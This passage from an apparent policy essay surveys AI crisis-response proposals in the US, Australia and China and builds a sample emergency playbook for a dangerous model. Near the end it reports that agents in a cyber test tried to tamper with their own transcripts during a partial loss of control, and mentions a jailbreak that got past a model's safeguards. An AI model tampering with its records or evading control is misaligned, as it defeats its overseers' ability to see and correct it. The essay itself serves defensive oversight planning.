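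The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argues that "reporting is not response" and finds no federal plan for how to respond once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The group works with American and European officials to test how well existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis. It has also called for a national database of AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A database could reveal patterns over months but would be less useful at the start of an emergency.

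### What Congress has done

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required the Defense Secretary to create an AI Futures Steering Committee to shape the department's strategy for advanced AI, study its effects and work out what resources the department needs. A separate team will set standards for assessing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) does not mention writing an emergency plan in its description of either group's job. The act also requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

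North Carolina congressman Harrigan tried to add the missing plans to the 2027 act. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June, would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the department's chief AI officer. Staff would run exercises on acute AI crises, then write plans for responding to them with developers, data-centre operators and other officials. They would also list gaps in the department's legal authority, contacts and personnel. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. They could spend 90 days or more working at an AI company or laboratory to keep their knowledge current.

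The department is well placed to plan for a Chinese breakthrough or an attempt to steal model weights, and much of the amendment concerns competition with China. It would be an odd choice to lead the response if an American company's AI agents hacked into hospitals or someone used a model to make a virus. Its plans would still help other agencies if it shared them.

The amendment had not become law by 1 December 2026, when Congress was still negotiating the 2027 act. By then, public debate over the bill was mostly about AI chip exports to China, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive.

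In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it will act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Members will use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. One of the three co-chairs, Nathaniel Moran, also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

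A caucus is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas, so a company could decline to answer its questions. A select committee could have that power. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled one out, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

### Proposals in other countries

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors want the Australian government to list AI as a separate hazard in its crisis framework and write a plan for it. The framework gives each type of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan. AI is not listed, so officials would probably fall back on the cyber plan. Grundy and Sadler made the proposal in The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), which also appeared in Open Forum as *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*.

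Grundy and Sadler would use Australia's existing National Coordination Mechanism rather than create a new office. The mechanism brings together everyone needed in a crisis, but AI developers, data-centre operators and safety experts mostly don't know it. They would introduce these groups to it before a crisis and settle who can authorise each response. They also want a review of Australia's critical infrastructure law, which does not treat running frontier models as a distinct source of risk.

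The Medicare breach four months later would have fitted the cyber plan well enough. The direct contacts with American companies and officials that Grundy and Sadler recommend might have led OpenAI to report it sooner, but a new hazard category would not have.

Their claim that China has a national AI crisis plan is overstated. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A national standards committee later issued guidance for generative AI providers. Zhang and colleagues call the country's preparations for AI emergencies underdeveloped.

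They propose using the four phases of Chinese emergency management: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. For prevention and early warning, a developer registering a generative AI service would first have to test for catastrophic risks and publish or file a safety policy with capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one. In the response phase, companies would suspend access to the model, including for their own staff, and cloud providers would cut off the computers it runs on.

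Voluntary promises have not achieved this. Three Chinese companies agreed in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that none has. However, registration applies to public services, so a model used only inside the company could avoid it. The researchers also admit that thresholds work best for dangers people have thought to measure.

Chinese officials can act without thresholds when they control the users. In early 2026 they restricted OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies because they were worried about data security. The restrictions would not stop a private developer or a criminal from running it.

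Britain and the EU have parts of a plan, such as UK AISI's tests and the EU's incident reports and cyber blueprint, but according to Grundy and Sadler, only China had a national plan in February 2026. International bodies could fill some of the gaps by extending their own procedures. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could cover financial shocks caused by AI.

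| Proposal | Home | Powers | Staff | First tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | New federal office | Advice and coordination | Specialists in AI, emergencies and defence | Forecasts, scenario plans, drills |
| CNAS | CAISI, with an interagency group | Voluntary testing, with a plan for making it compulsory | CAISI's testers and other agencies' specialists | Tests, contingency plans, exercises |
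| Harrigan | Defense Department | Planning for the department | Half or more of technical staff with advanced training or equivalent experience | Exercises, response plans, a report in 180 days |
| The Strategist | Australia's crisis framework | Existing powers, with a review of infrastructure law | Existing coordinators, AI companies and outside experts | A new hazard category and a plan |
| Zhang and colleagues | China's AI regulators | Refusing registration | Regulators and developers' testers | Thresholds and tests for catastrophic risk |

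### A sample playbook

The table combines steps from these proposals into a playbook for an American official who receives a credible report of a dangerous model. Wasil and colleagues set the 48-hour limit for halting development, securing the weights and gathering experts. The other timings are suggestions that officials would need to test in exercises.

| When | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 1. A duty officer calls the developer and its cloud provider from a prepared list | Wasil and colleagues |
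| | 2. The officer compares the report with agreed criteria | Somani and colleagues |
| | 3. The officer alerts the president's national security advisers | Wasil and colleagues |
| First day | 4. The developer secures the weights | Wasil and colleagues |
| | 5. Data-centre operators pause the dangerous workload | Chan and colleagues |
| | 6. Cloud providers search for unauthorised copies | Zhang and colleagues |
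| | 7. Officials gather AI and national security experts | Wasil and colleagues |
| First week | 8. CAISI and specialist agencies test the model | CNAS |
| | 9. Outside experts start work under contracts signed beforehand | O’Brien and colleagues |
| | 10. Officials decide whether to restrict access, change settings or withdraw a service, after checking who depends on it | The Strategist |
| First month | 11. The agency and the developer change the developer's safety procedures | *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* |
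| | 12. Investigators hold a "blameless" review, which looks for failures without punishing people | Zhang and colleagues |
| | 13. Staff rehearse the incident in a tabletop exercise | Zhang and colleagues |

Securing the weights comes before the large meeting because each person who hears about the model could leak its existence to a thief. The first calls should go to very few people for the same reason.

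An hour of phone calls may be too long if AI agents are already attacking. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a playbook has to allow for AI that acts faster than people can respond. The developer should therefore be free to pause its agents first and call afterwards. It should also copy its records to a place the agents cannot reach. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts in the Hugging Face incident.

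### A new office or a new mandate?

The playbook is one way to test whether a new office is necessary. A new office could supply the duty officer for the first three steps. CAISI, cloud providers and other existing organisations could do most of the rest if they had instructions and contracts. Step 5 would still need the company's consent or a new law, whichever office the duty officer worked for. Congress would achieve more by enacting a narrow pause power than by creating an office without one.

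The argument for a new office is that existing agencies each see only part of the problem. CISA might treat a warning about a model's scientific ability as another agency's responsibility, and the health department might not understand it. A dedicated team would also keep working on AI between crises, when other agencies have more urgent work.

But a new office takes time to hire staff and earn developers' trust, and a president can neglect it, as happened to the pandemic office. A small permanent duty team inside an existing agency, with written authority to call the White House and convene other agencies, would provide most of the benefit. CAISI is the obvious host because it has the testers, but its recent turnover would leave the team as vulnerable as a new office unless Congress gives CAISI a stable legal basis.

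### Unread plans and the wrong crisis

A playbook is useless if the people in charge haven't read it, as may have happened with the American pandemic playbook. Exercises help, but a yearly one could easily miss leaders who stay as briefly as CAISI's recent directors, so each new director would need a briefing in the first week and a short drill soon afterwards. Somebody also has to fix the faults an exercise reveals, which the British authorities failed to do before the Northern Rock crisis.

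Planners may also prepare for the wrong crisis. Wasil and colleagues wrote three scenarios in 2024, and two incidents two years later only partly matched them. In their biological scenario, users get past the safeguards of a model that anyone can download, so prevention is the only good option. The Fable 5 jailbreak also involved broken safeguards, but Anthropic still controlled the model and could switch it off. Officials who followed the biological plan literally would have missed that option, which was the most effective response. The Hugging Face breach was a partial loss of control, but it came from agents in a cyber test and involved none of the runaway research in the loss-of-control scenario.

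The general steps would have worked better than the detailed scenarios. In both incidents, officials needed to reach the developer quickly, get independent experts and know which systems to stop. Those preparations are worth making before anyone knows what the next crisis will be. Some dangers still need their own instructions. For example, once a model's weights are public, pausing the developer's computers won't stop others from running it, so officials should go straight to warning hospitals, utilities and DNA suppliers.
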